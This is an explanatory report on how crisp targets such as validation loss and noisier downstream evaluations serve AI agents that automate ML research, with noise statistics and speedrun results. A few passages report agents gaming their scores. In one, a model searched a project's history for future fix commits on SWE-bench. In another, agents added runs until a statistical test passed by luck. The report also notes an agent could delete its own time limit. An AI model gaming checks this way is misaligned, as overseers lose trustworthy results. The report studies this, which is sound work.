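# Training loss and downstream evaluation as targets for automated machine learning research

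## What is a crisp target, and why does automated research need one?

Automated machine learning research uses AI agents to improve the methods people use to train AI models. An agent here is a language model that can write code, run it and act on the output. It changes something in a training recipe, trains a model with the new recipe, reads a score and decides whether to keep the change. That score is the agent's target. Some targets are numbers that a short program can compute in seconds and that hardly anyone in the field disputes. The best known is the loss on held-out text, which measures how well a language model predicts writing it did not see in training. Other targets are meant to measure qualities such as helpfulness, honesty or skill at office work. Measuring these may take hours, give a different result on a second try, or depend on who is judging. How much of this research agents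 can do, and how fast, depends largely on which kind of target they have.

### The research loop

The loop has five steps: propose a change, implement it, run the experiment, score the result, and keep or discard the change. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) released *autoresearch*, a small public project that uses all five steps to let an agent experiment overnight on a small language model with a single graphics processor (GPU). The project has three main files. The first prepares the data and holds the scoring function, and the agent may not change it. The second holds the model, the training loop and the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's weights), and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions in plain English, which the human edits. Each training run lasts five minutes, so the agent completes about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

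*karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of notes on the code, describes the decision rule. If the score improved, the agent commits the change to the version history and builds on it, and if the score got worse, it resets the file to its earlier state. When a run crashes, the agent tries a few repairs and then moves on. Its instructions forbid it to stop and ask a human. Researchers call this procedure hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing the method and keeping whatever raises the score.

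Software can repeat most of these steps easily. Proposing and implementing a change only requires generating some text. Running the experiment takes computing time, which adds up for a large model, but it needs nobody's attention and many machines can do it at once. Keeping or discarding the change takes one command. The effort needed for scoring, however, depends on what the researcher wants to know. In Karpathy's project, a function call returns the score. If a person instead had to read samples from each new model for 15 minutes to judge whether it wrote better than the last one, a night's 100 experiments would require 25 hours of reading, and a faster agent would add to the backlog.

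The score also matters because an agent that tries 100 changes and keeps whatever scores higher will keep lucky readings and loopholes along with real improvements. A human who runs three experiments a week has time to question an odd result, but the agent relies only on the score.

### What training loss measures

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer a bare question. The later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant or an agent. They include fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the tendencies that lead to reward.

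The score for pretraining is cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.61. Averaged over the N tokens of a text:

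loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before i)

Loss is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm. The average loss per token on text that the developers kept out of training is called the validation loss, and lower is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3.28 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity of about 26.6, which means that the model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as a choice among 27 equally likely tokens. Perplexity ranks models in the same order as loss, so either can be used to compare them.

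Loss per token has one serious defect as a yardstick. The program that cuts text into tokens, the tokenizer, differs from model to model, and a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to produce longer tokens. Each longer token carries more text and is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model has learned just as much. Bits per byte removes the dependence by dividing by the length of the raw text:

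bits per byte = (summed loss in nats) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. If a token covers 4.5 bytes on average, the loss of 3.28 nats per token equals 3.28 / (0.693 × 4.5), or about 1.05 bits per byte. A model whose tokens cover only 3 bytes on average and whose loss is 2.19 nats per token has nearly the same result, 2.19 / (0.693 × 3), or about 1.05 bits per byte. The two models predict the text equally well, even though the second has a much lower loss per token. A compression program that used either model's predictions could in principle store the text in about 1.05 bits per byte instead of the original 8.

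Karpathy chose bits per byte as his project's only metric because results have to stay comparable even if his agent redesigns the model. The agent minimizes the bits per byte that a model can reach in five minutes on one machine, and Karpathy warns that results from different hardware are not comparable. Someone also had to choose the held-out text, but once these choices are fixed, no one needs to interpret the result.

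### The kinds of downstream evaluation

A downstream evaluation is any test of what a trained model can do or how it behaves, as opposed to its loss. Nathan Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, from his course on post-training, describes most of the kinds now in use.

The oldest kind is the benchmark with an answer key, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) or GSM8K (school maths problems). For a base model, the scoring program usually compares the probabilities the model gives each answer option. This involves no random sampling, so the result is the same every time. For a post-trained model, the program lets the model write out an answer, extracts the final letter or number, and checks that it exactly matches the key. Extraction is fragile. Lambert cites a finding that a format mismatch alone can take a model's score from 60% to near zero.

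With code, a test suite takes the place of the key: the model writes a program, the suite runs it, and the program passes or fails. Since a model's attempts vary, evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They collect n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c attempts that pass, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n all fail. If 3 attempts out of 10 pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is about 0.92.

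In multi-step agent tasks, the model gets a goal and a sandbox (an isolated computer with files and tools) and works there for minutes or hours. Evaluators are then measuring the harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory, as well as the model itself. Lambert reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one on one environment of ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive puzzles. Scores also depend on time limits. GPT-5.2 scored 6 to 15 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, when it was rerun with limits three to five times longer.

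Many requests have no answer key or test suite, so evaluators use judges instead. On a preference arena such as Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare two anonymous answers, and the site turns their votes into a ranking. A model judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Lambert traces the practice to the chat models of 2022 and 2023, when the questions became open-ended. Evaluators later adopted model judges even for questions with an answer key, because a model handles oddly formatted answers better than a rigid extraction rule does.

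Behavioural audits look for conduct such as deception or sabotage, rather than measuring skill. The auditor, often another model, places the model under test in invented situations and studies what it does. *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) lists the decisions that go into automating such a search: which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment, how to interpret each transcript, and how to present the results. Two careful auditors could make each of these decisions differently.

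### Five questions to ask of a target

Every kind of evaluation above can produce a number, so an agent could optimize for any of them. Five questions help decide whether it should: how many resources one measurement takes, how noisy the measurement is, whether experts agree on what it means, how easily an agent can game it, and whether it tracks what people want.

The time and money needed to score an experiment vary widely. Getting a score in Karpathy's project takes five minutes on one GPU, and almost all of that time is training. Lambert cites an estimate that a thorough run of a modern suite of agent tasks can cost more than $100,000. At that price, scoring a hundred experiments would cost over $10 million, not including training.

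Noise limits how small an improvement the loop can detect. During the development of Olmo 3, an open language model, Lambert's team ran the same benchmarks three times on each of 14 models. The standard deviation between runs was 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. An agent that kept every one-point gain on GPQA would keep many changes that scored higher only by chance. Averaging over repeated runs makes a score less noisy but multiplies the compute needed. These figures exclude seed noise, the variation from training the same recipe again with different random numbers.

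Experts can disagree about what a score means even when it is easy to compute and consistent. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer is oganesson. Lambert objects that oganesson is probably a solid, is probably reactive, and exists only because laboratories made a few atoms of it. A program can match answers against that key perfectly, but a chemist would mark the matching answer wrong.

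Reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, becomes an urgent problem when agents do the research. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real bugs in public software, one open model searched the project's history for the future commit containing the fix in 24% of its attempts. Validation loss is harder to fake, but an agent may still be able to tamper with the setup around it. In Karpathy's project, the file that the agent edits also enforces the five-minute limit, and according to the notes on the code, there is no technical barrier to the agent deleting that limit. Written instructions were enough in practice, at least with Claude as the agent. That is reassuring about one model in one setup, but instructions alone are weak protection for a loop meant to run unattended.

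Validation loss does worst on the remaining question, whether the score is itself the goal. People want a model that can do things, and low loss is only a proxy for that. Google used AlphaEvolve, a system that generates candidate solutions and tests them, to look for the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. In that problem, by contrast, the hexagon's size is both the score and the goal, so an agent that overfits to the score is still solving the problem.

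The hexagon example comes from an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which has a similar list. Wei asks whether everyone agrees on what a good solution is, whether checking one takes only seconds, whether many checks can run at once, whether the check correlates closely with quality, and whether it grades solutions by degree. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Grading by degree matters a great deal for hill-climbing, because an agent can't tell from a bare pass or fail whether it is getting closer to a solution. Averaging over many pass-or-fail problems makes the score somewhat more gradual. Wei's list does not mention gaming, and it treats poor tracking of quality as a form of noise. It is useful to separate poor tracking from noise, because a target can give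 the same score to three decimal places on every run and still measure the wrong thing.

Wei's evidence for the law is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks that researchers proposed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he also points out, a benchmark that is hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. The forum post *benchmarking real work* concludes that benchmarks oversample tasks suited to hill-climbing and so tend to overstate what models can do. It adds that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand, but its evidence for this is only anecdotal.

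### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguished crisp from fuzzy tasks in a November 2024 post, *Crisp and fuzzy tasks*. Bowkis and colleagues restate the distinction as a spectrum. At the crisp end, the criteria for success are clear, people can verify the result, and experts reliably agree on it, as they do about a mathematical proof. At the fuzzy end, the criteria are hard to specify and reasonable experts may disagree, for instance about what a research paper implies. People can supervise some fuzzy tasks better than others. They reliably recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though hardly anyone could write down the criteria for one. On other fuzzy tasks human judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, is full of such tasks.

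A fuzzy task may still have a true answer. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Leike's examples include whether a statement is true and whether a human came to harm during an agent's long series of actions. He says the true answer exists, but researchers usually have only proxies for it. Developers can pay people to supply the answers for now, but he expects that to stop working eventually.

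The same distinction applies to targets in research loops. A target is crisp if a fixed rule computes its value and experts agree on what that value means. A fuzzy target has no agreed rule for success, so competent judges can differ. A crisp target must meet both conditions. The oganesson question has a fixed rule, but experts don't agree on what the result means. An arena's vote count is computed exactly, but people can still dispute what the winning model is better at.

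The boundary between crisp tasks and others is blurry. Bowkis and colleagues give writing the code for an experiment as an example of a crisp task, which seems too generous. A test suite can confirm that a programming-contest entry works, but no program can confirm that an experiment tests what the researcher had in mind. Bowkis and colleagues partly concede this when they write that agents' seemingly crisp tasks "contain many judgement calls about details". The implementing step in the research loop is therefore easy to repeat but still needs checking, because the loop discards a change if a bug lowers its score but keeps it if a bug inflates the score.

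How expensive a target is to measure is separate from how fuzzy it is. The forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that the "hard to verify" category lumps together very different tasks. In a reply, one reader singles out tasks that are merely expensive to verify and expects AI to automate them much sooner than the rest. The validation loss of a very large model is an example, because the training run is expensive but the result is unambiguous. A single vote between two chatbot answers takes a few seconds but settles very little. The AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that its experiments on whether a language model helps people carry out scientific tasks are easy to interpret but slow, expensive and hard to run at scale. Automated question sets are easy to run, but AISI finds that their results can be difficult to interpret.

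Pretraining and post-training can each have crisp or fuzzy targets, although loss belongs to pretraining and chatbot votes to post-training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common form of post-training, a program compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against tests. An agent that tunes this stage can target the share of correct answers on new problems, which is about as crisp as validation loss, though noisier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is also post-training, but its target is fuzzy because the reward comes from a model of what people prefer. Pretraining has a fuzzy target when a team filters the training text to make the finished model less offensive, because the team has to decide what counts as offensive and validation loss can't help with that decision.

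## How much measurement does it take to detect a real improvement?

Seed noise arises because each training run starts from different random weights and usually reads the training text in a different order. An improvement has to stand out from this noise before an agent can recognise it. Statisticians have a standard formula for how much measurement this takes. They first choose how often they will accept a difference that isn't there, conventionally 5% of the time, and how often they want to catch a real one, conventionally 80%. The second figure is the power of the experiment. If single measurements have a standard deviation of σ and the true difference between two recipes is Δ, each recipe needs

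n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

measurements. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Because Δ enters as a square, detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many measurements.

### Seed noise in the loss

For validation loss, σ can be very small, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as quickly as possible. On its optimizer track, contestants train a model with 124 million parameters and try to reach a loss of 3.28 nats per token in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a version that the company set up for AI agents in 2026. To claim a record, an agent trains its recipe eight times on seeds it cannot change. A checking program accepts the claim only if the mean of the eight losses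 is below 3.27859. The threshold is lower than 3.28 so that a recipe whose true mean loss is 3.28 would pass by luck only about one time in a thousand.

This rule implies that seed noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0013 nats for a single run. A normally distributed quantity falls at least 3.09 standard deviations below its mean one time in a thousand, so the margin of 0.00141 must be about 3.09 standard errors of an eight-run mean. One standard error is then 0.00046, and the standard deviation of a single run is √8, or 2.83, times that. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a contributor's account of work on the same speedrun, reports a noise floor of about 0.0014 nats with eight runs, which agrees well if it refers to the spread of single runs.

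With σ at 0.0013 nats, detecting a difference of 0.002 nats takes 15.7 × (0.0013/0.002)² ≈ 6.6 runs of each recipe, which rounds up to seven. One run of each can detect only differences of about 0.005 nats or more, but that is enough to rule out bad ideas. *modded nanoGPT WR* gave each idea a single run first, then gave those that passed eight runs. About a third failed the first run, including one that trained 15% faster but finished 0.04 nats above the target loss, roughly 30 times σ.

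The guarantee depends on fixing the number of runs in advance. In earlier experiments, Prime Intellect found that agents abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. If an agent can add runs one at a time and stop as soon as the mean falls below the threshold, each run gives it another chance to pass by luck.

Comparing two recipes on shared seeds takes even fewer runs. If both recipes start from the same random weights and read the text in the same order, a lucky start helps both, and subtracting one loss from the other removes the luck they share. If the two losses have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the number of seeds needed falls from n to n × (1 − ρ). With an illustrative correlation of 0.9, a comparison that needed seven runs of each recipe would need only one.

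Even runs with the same recipe and seed give slightly different losses, because GPU arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) gives figures for noise within one seed and across seeds, using an adapted version of Karpathy's *autoresearch* code. Ten-minute runs repeated on one seed had standard deviations of 0.0001 to 0.0007 bits per byte. Across five seeds, the confidence interval for the best recipe implies a standard deviation of about 0.0025. Prime Intellect deliberately did not tell the agents about the same-seed noise, but they discovered it in 42 of about 100 runs, and several redesigned their screening to account for it.

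A shared seed helps only if the two recipes respond to it similarly, which is plausible for a small change to the optimizer but much less so for a change to the model's size. Chavarro Polania also trained six quite different recipes for three lengths of time on the same five seeds. Seed effects shared by all the recipes explained 0.4% of the variation in loss, while noise they did not share explained 1.2%. A gain on one seed may also be specific to that seed, so comparing on several is safer.

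Seed noise varies a lot between setups. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats for a model with 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens, about six times the speedrun's figure. With that much noise, detecting a difference of 0.002 nats would take about 260 runs of each recipe. An agent therefore has to measure the noise in its own setup. Prime Intellect gave its agents a noise estimate that was slightly too large, and in 62 of the runs the agents measured the noise themselves. Those runs were concentrated at the top of the results, although stronger models may simply be more likely to check.

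Running more seeds reduces only random error. It will not help when a new optimizer loses to an old one because nobody has found a good learning rate for it yet. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with many randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The speedrun's seed noise is about 0.0004 bits per byte, so a badly chosen setting can change the loss hundreds of times more than an unlucky seed. This problem is smaller for an agent that starts from a well-tuned baseline, but the agent still favours the old recipe if it tunes only that one.

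### Error bars on a benchmark

Benchmark accuracy has a further source of error, because the questions are only a sample of those the evaluators could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way. If two models differ by one point and each answers its own set of questions, the sample-size formula with σ² = 0.25 and Δ = 0.01 gives about 39,000 questions for each model.

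Giving both models the same questions can lower this number, because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out and only those on which they disagree add noise. If they disagree on a share d of the questions, the comparison needs about 7.85 × d / Δ² questions. Two unrelated models at 50% accuracy disagree half the time, so comparing them still takes about 39,000. Comparing two versions of one model that disagree on 10% of questions takes about 7,850.

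In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends pairing because it improves precision without requiring more questions. In his worked example, two models' scores vary continuously from 0 to 1 and correlate at 0.5, and he calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. His assumptions give 727, because pairing at that correlation halves the variance, but he reduced it by only a third. His recommended minimum of 1,000 questions for new evaluations is enough to detect a three-point difference, but a one-point difference takes nine times as many questions as a three-point one.

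These figures all assume independent questions, but many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the grouping. The larger error makes the test only about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

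Sampling a model's answers adds noise to its score. According to Miller, if the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score. Resampling can remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For questions with one-token answers, using the probability the model gives to the correct answer gets the full two-thirds reduction without resampling.

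Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, may not make its score more precise. In one of Miller's examples, the variance stays the same as with a single sampled answer, and resampling can no longer reduce it. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, reports that one model's scores at temperature zero varied by less than half a point across three reruns. The paper warns against using that figure to judge whether two models differ, because the choice of questions creates more uncertainty.

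### Seed noise in benchmark scores

Pairing and resampling can show that one trained model is better than another, but a research loop has to show that one recipe is better than another, which requires training with each recipe more than once. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using three runs that differed only in their seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks interpreting differences smaller than this spread between training sets, and the repeated runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

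If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a one-point gain would take about 300 fine-tuning runs of each recipe. That estimate is shaky because the standard deviation comes from only three runs, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos give it a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Most of the spread also comes from one bad run, in which the model failed to produce the requested answer line 41% of the time. Other properties hardly varied between runs. The typical length of the model's reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words, so a score for brevity would have been far less noisy than accuracy.

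Improvements are easier to detect in pretraining experiments when the score is an average over many benchmarks. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of preparing web text by training a 400-million-parameter model on each resulting corpus, with five seeds. The benchmark average had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across seeds and differed by 1.2 points between the two corpora. Every run on the better corpus scored higher than every run on the other. At that noise level, three runs per corpus would be enough to detect a one-point difference.

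Individual benchmarks are less dependable. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model varied widely across eight seeds, even when only the starting weights changed. Comparing runs that share a seed doesn't always help. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports the effect of an extra training stage for each of three seeds. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, a spread nearly as wide as the baseline's 1.6 points. The stage produced large gains on two other benchmarks with every seed.

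### Signal relative to noise

A repeatable score is still useless for comparing recipes if every recipe gets the same result. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures both signal and noise. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by the average of those scores. Measuring noise this way requires no extra training, and it is a good substitute for retraining with different random seeds because it accounts for over 80% of the variation in seed noise across benchmarks.

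The team calculated the ratio for models with one billion parameters trained on 25 collections of text. They scored each benchmark with its usual metric, such as accuracy, and also by the bits per byte the model needed to predict the correct answers.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 |
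| Minerva MATH (harder maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| Average of 30 tasks | 10.0 | 31.5 |

The difference is largest on maths and code. Models this small have near-zero accuracy on these problems, but the probability they give to a correct solution still rises as they improve. On the 30-task average, the ratio roughly triples. Since the number of runs depends on the square of the noise, an agent using the usual scores would need about ten times as many runs to tell the same models apart.

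Adding questions does not always help. Heineman and colleagues found that a set of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full test. Another team had identified 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, and half of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. Averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints also reduced noise, but required a few more evaluations.

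### The best of many scores

The sample sizes so far apply to one planned comparison. An agent that picks the best of many scores must also allow for the luck in the highest score. If 27 versions of a model are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution, the highest score will be on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean. On a test of 1,000 questions at 50% accuracy, the winner would look 3.2 points better than it is. If all 27 versions answer the same questions, they share some of the error, and at a correlation of 0.5 the winner's lead over the average version shrinks to 2.2 points. A developer who enters many private versions in a preference arena and publishes the best one benefits from the same luck.

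Loss readings have this selection bias too, but on a smaller scale. The lowest reading among 100 equally good recipes would be 2.5 standard deviations below the true loss, or about 0.003 nats with the speedrun's noise. In a hill-climbing loop, that reading becomes the score to beat, so the agent may reject later changes that do help.

A strict significance threshold reduces the number of useless changes that pass as improvements. Among 100 useless changes, a test at the 5% level would pass two or three, while at the 0.1% level there is only about a 10% chance that any would pass. The other remedy is to retest the winning change on new seeds or new questions, because results that weren't used to choose it aren't biased in its favour.

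Prime Intellect's comparison of AI models has some selection bias because the company launched at least three runs for most models and continued the best one after about 24 hours. Two runs of the same model were typically 54 training steps apart at that point, which suggests the best of three was about 40 steps ahead of an average run.

### Getting more from each run

Agents usually test one change at a time, so each run gives information about only one setting. Factorial screening varies several settings at once. Chavarro Polania applied it to five: model depth, model width, learning rate, batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) and the share of training during which the learning rate decreases. Each setting had a low and a high value, which gives 32 combinations, and the design used 16 of them. Each setting was high in eight runs and low in the other eight, with the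 other settings evenly mixed within both groups.

The effect of batch size is then the mean loss of the eight large-batch runs minus the mean loss of the eight small-batch runs. Regrouping the same 16 runs gives the effects of depth and the other three settings. Each effect has a standard error of σ × √(1/8 + 1/8), or half the seed noise. With the speedrun's noise, 16 runs could detect differences of about 0.002 nats in all five settings. Testing one change at a time with the same precision would take 48 runs, eight for the baseline and eight for each change.

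Because the design leaves out half of the combinations, it cannot separate the joint effect of two settings from the joint effect of the other three, so it works best when effects roughly add up. They did not quite add up in five-minute follow-up runs, where extra depth raised the loss by 0.023 bits per byte and its interaction with width was nearly half as large.

Chavarro Polania ran the full screen with five seeds per combination. In ten-minute runs, the larger batch raised the loss by 0.035 bits per byte, greater depth by 0.018 and greater width by 0.006, while the higher learning rate lowered it by 0.0045. The wind-down had no detectable effect, though it had appeared to raise the loss by 0.045 in the earlier two-minute runs, which used a single seed. Noise is a likely explanation for the difference, but Chavarro Polania never repeated the full two-minute screen with new seeds, so the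 longer training may also have contributed.

Screening did no better than random picking at finding good recipes. In three of five sets of 16 random picks, the best pick at least matched the best recipe from the original screen. The best pick in every set had the smaller batch size and the shallower model, the settings the screen had identified as mattering most. An agent that only needs a good recipe can therefore pick at random from a space this small, but it won't learn why the recipe works.

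### What one reading costs

The price of a measurement varies even more than the number of measurements required. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the record time on the speedrun's main track as 2 minutes 20 seconds on eight H100 GPUs. The table below assumes $2 per GPU-hour, $1 per million tokens of model output and one minute per human vote. The answer length is the median for the original Qwen model in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's tests, and the agent-task cost is the estimate Lambert cites.

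| What the evaluator compares | One reading | Detecting a small gain |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of two speedrun recipes | 2 min 20 s, about $0.60 | 14 runs for 0.002 nats: 33 minutes, about $9 |
| Accuracy of two finished models | one answer of about 1,800 tokens | 39,000 questions each for one point: about $140 |
| Accuracy of two fine-tuning recipes | one fine-tuning run and 1,000 questions | about 600 runs for one point |
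| Human votes between two models | one minute of a person's time | 19,600 votes to detect a 51% win rate: about 330 hours |
| Two models on a suite of agent tasks | over $100,000 | over $200,000 before any repeats |

The rows describe different improvements, since nats don't convert to benchmark points at a fixed rate, but they do show which measurements take the most compute. Asking a finished model more questions takes little, so reducing question-sampling error is mostly a matter of having enough good questions. Accuracy is a compute-intensive target for a research loop because it requires retraining. The 600 runs in the third row come from an unusually noisy experiment, and six would be enough with the noise in *ReScraper*.

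## What have AI agents achieved when the target is validation loss?

Since 2025, several groups have let agents work on validation loss for days at a time, most using the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun's main track is scored by training time on eight H100 GPUs, and contestants may change almost anything, from the model's design to the GPU code. The optimizer track is scored by training steps instead, and contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and a few related settings.

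### Reproducing known records

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce known improvements, which is easier than research. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent starts with the training script behind one main-track record and tries to match the next record. The agent may also get a hint in one of three formats, ranging from pseudocode to a description like those in research papers. The score is the share of the speed-up that the agent recovers. If the next record cut training from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent got it down to 9, the agent recovered half.

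Agents built on the reasoning models of early 2025, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, struggled even when given hints that described the answer. According to a summary of *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, the best of them achieved less than half of the human speed-up. Those models are now long out of date.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Karpathy ran his research loop on nanochat, his project for training small chatbots, which he had already tuned carefully by hand. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent spent about two days on a 12-layer model, tried roughly 700 changes, and kept about 20 that lowered the validation loss. The gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model, where the combined changes cut the "time to GPT-2" from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%.

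That last figure is based on a downstream score rather than loss. According to nanochat's documentation on Mintlify, the clock stops when a model beats GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on a score called CORE. So changes the agent picked because they lowered a small model's loss also helped a larger model on a different measure. This is better evidence than a lower loss alone, but it is a single result for 20 changes combined.

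Karpathy then told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun's public code. He reported on Hacker News that this second round cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Much of the agent's work was tuning, but it also wrote new architecture code, some of which helped.

Critics on Hacker News called the project a reinvention of hyperparameter tuning, the search for good values of settings such as the learning rate. One argued that Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next setting to try, would have found most of the changes much faster. Karpathy answered that his agent can change the code in any way and learns as it goes, but he conceded that it defaults to something like tuning when its instructions are vague. He had briefly considered the name "autotune". The critic offered no test of Bayesian optimization on the same budget, so the claim about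 speed remains a guess. The claim is plausible for batch sizes and learning rates but weak for the second round's architecture changes, which no search over a fixed list of settings could have produced.

Other commenters worried that five-minute runs favour changes that help early in training but hurt later, which is part of the larger question of whether gains survive at scale. They also looked at an experiment in which an agent with 16 GPUs reached the same loss as a single-GPU agent in about an eighth of the time, using about twice as much compute. With 16 GPUs, the agent launches a dozen experiments at once, so none of them can build on the others' results.

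*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran the loop overnight on company data and got a 19% gain from 37 experiments. Lütke's post is the only evidence for that number. Karpathy concluded more generally that agents can optimize any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" or has a proxy that takes less compute, such as the result of training a smaller network.

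### Agents in the speedrun's record book

The speedrun has a public history, so agents' contributions can be compared with people's. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reviewed that history in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records on the main track and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

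METR's analyst used Claude Code to help grade each record by how non-obvious the idea was (shallow, moderate, deep or breakthrough) and by its origin. Imported ideas came straight from a paper or library, adapted ideas needed significant changes, and invented ideas originated in the speedrun. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. These factors multiply to give the total 31-fold speedup, of which shallow and moderate changes account for about 21-fold. One record gained 30% by adopting a newly released library.

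Four records credit an AI agent alongside a human. Hiverge's agent improved how the work is spread across GPUs, and the agents from Intology and Aster Lab sped up low-level GPU code. Station, an agent from Dualverse AI, changed the learning-rate schedule and added a stage of training on short sequences. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

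METR rated all four as shallow to moderate, and as imported or adapted. METR points out that a random handful of recent human records would look much the same, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The list of records also omits failed attempts, the compute each agent used, and how much its human partner steered it. Learning any of that required someone to run the agents and publish the logs.

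### Ten thousand runs with internet access

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in May in which two agents worked on the speedrun's optimizer track for two weeks, using the company's idle GPUs. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7. Together they made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 H200 GPU hours, or roughly $28,000 at $2 an hour. At the start, the track's reference optimizer needed 3,500 steps to reach the target loss and the best public record was 3,225, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. By the end, Claude needed 2,930 steps and Codex 2,950, while the best human record was 2,990.

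The reference optimizer, Muon, was itself an invention of the speedrun, and developers have since used it to train much larger models. At each step an optimizer computes an update for every weight matrix in the model. A few directions usually dominate such a matrix, and Muon evens them out. The strength of each direction is a number called a singular value, and Muon repeatedly applies a polynomial

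x → ax + bx³ + cx⁵

which, with suitable coefficients, pushes every singular value towards 1. Many of the ideas the agents tried are small variations on this step. NorMuon, for example, rescales the rows of the matrix after the polynomial, and MuonEq normalizes the matrix before it. Although the two are close relatives, Codex took about 74 hours to get from testing NorMuon to testing MuonEq.
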